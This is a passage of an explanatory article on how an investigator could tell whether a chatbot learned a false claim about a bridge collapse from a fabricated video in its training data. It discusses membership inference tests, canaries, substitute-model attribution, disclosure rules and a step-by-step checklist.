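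Image benchmarks have the same problem. In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a small image classifier trained on 300 pictures did better than most membership tests on two benchmarks, again without access to the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports similar results on most benchmarks that combine text with images or other media. It cites a study that separated training images from new ones in one benchmark with a score of 94.9%, because the new images were AI-generated. A test developed on such a benchmark might classify any generated picture as new, and so fail to detect that a model had trained on the Alder Bridge video.

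Better tests may be possible. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that strong attacks can succeed on pretrained language models, but that the best ones often take too much computation to run at that scale. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, match training examples and new examples on three properties to measure accuracy more fairly. They also search OLMo 2's open training data to make sure that the new examples aren't in it, which nobody outside the company that made a closed model can do for that model.

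Near-copies can cause false positives even in a good test. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag new examples that closely resemble a training example. A positive result for the bridge video might therefore mean that the model trained on a repost or on a different video of a similar bridge.

False alarms matter most when few of the suspicious clips were in the training data. If 5% of them were in it, and a test flags 30% of those and 5% of the rest, then only about 24% of the flagged clips were in the training data.

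### Planting a marker in advance

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that there are sounder kinds of proof than membership inference. These include extracting a substantial piece of the training data, watermarking published data, and using a canary, which is invented text that a website's owner chooses at random and publishes so that it can be recognised later.

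For example, the highway authority could write 1,000 meaningless sentences, choose one at random and hide it on its web page about the Alder Bridge. When a new model came out, the authority would measure the probability the model assigned to each sentence. If the model had never trained on the page, the published sentence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. This calculation is valid because the authority chose the sentence at random, so the model could equally well have seen any of the other 999.

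An investigator can't run this test on a hoax that is already online, because nobody chose the video at random from a set of alternatives. The test also needs a score for each sentence, which many chatbots don't provide. Even a clear result would show only that the model had trained on the page, not that it learned a particular claim there.

### Using a substitute model

Another option is to train a similar model and run the attribution on that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They trained substitutes on the same data as a target model, calculated influence scores, and measured how well the scores predicted the results of retraining the target on 50 random subsets of the data. A perfect prediction would score 1.

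When the target was a small image classifier, a substitute with the same design scored 0.32. A substitute with a similar design and 1.5% as many parameters scored 0.21, but a larger one with a less similar design scored 0.10. When the target was GPT-2, a substitute with the same design scored 0.17, and a related model about 3% of the size scored 0.10. Training the substitutes to imitate the target's answers hardly helped. An outsider therefore needs to know the target's basic design, which companies often keep secret, and even then the predictions are weak.

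Zhang and colleagues also calculated influence scores with GPT-2 before finetuning it on the data. These scores did slightly better than those from the finetuned model, 0.18 compared with 0.16. This is convenient for choosing training data, but it suggests that the scores may be weak evidence of what a particular model learned.

All these experiments require the complete training data. Without it, an outsider could still finetune an open model on the fabricated video and its caption and see whether its answers start to treat the collapse as real. That would show that a model can learn the claim from this material, but not that the chatbot did.

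### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. Zhang and colleagues also mention two American proposals, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 and the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, which would require companies to notify government bodies about their data sources.

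A summary describes collections of data, so it can't identify a single clip. If it lists a video website with a billion clips, and the developer used ten million of them, a randomly chosen clip has a 1% chance of having been used. Even if the hoax was downloaded, the developer may have filtered it out before training, or used a few frames with a new machine-written caption. A summary is more useful for ruling out a source, for instance if the developer states that it used no video from the web.

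### Investigating one claim

Suppose a chatbot says that the Alder Bridge collapsed on 3 May, and the only source for the event is a fabricated video. An investigator could make these checks in order:

1. Repeat the question in new conversations with search switched off. If the claim disappears, look for a web page instead.

2. Ask what happened in detail, without suggesting an answer. Perhaps the video shows a blue van stopping on the second arch, and no caption or article mentions it. If the chatbot keeps describing the van, its training data probably included the footage or a machine-written description of it. If it knows only the name and the date, it could have learned them from a caption. If the model can draw, a near-exact copy of a frame would be strong evidence that it trained on some version of the video.

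3. Find the earliest copy of the video and check that it appeared before the model's training data ended. Then collect the reposts, captions, transcripts and articles that followed.

4. Check whether the bridge fell, using evidence independent of the video. A provenance record may show how someone made the video. If there isn't one, software may be able to identify the generator. *SWIFT* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy across five video generators, using only 20 sample videos. These checks can show that the claim is false, but they don't show where the chatbot learned it.

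5. Read the developer's public summary, then ask the developer to search its training data for similar frames and for the text that accompanied them. A match shows that the model could have learned the claim from this material. If the search finds nothing, the developer may still have missed a reworded article.

6. If the developer agrees, retrain a smaller model without the frames, without the related text, and without either. If the claim disappears only when the text is missing, the smaller model learned it from the words. This is the only check on the list that tests cause directly, though the full-sized model may have learned differently.

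7. If the developer refuses, run a membership test that compares the video with similar generated videos that nobody has published. A positive result would make it more likely that the model trained on the video or a near-copy. It would not show that the chatbot learned about the collapse from the footage rather than from an article about it.
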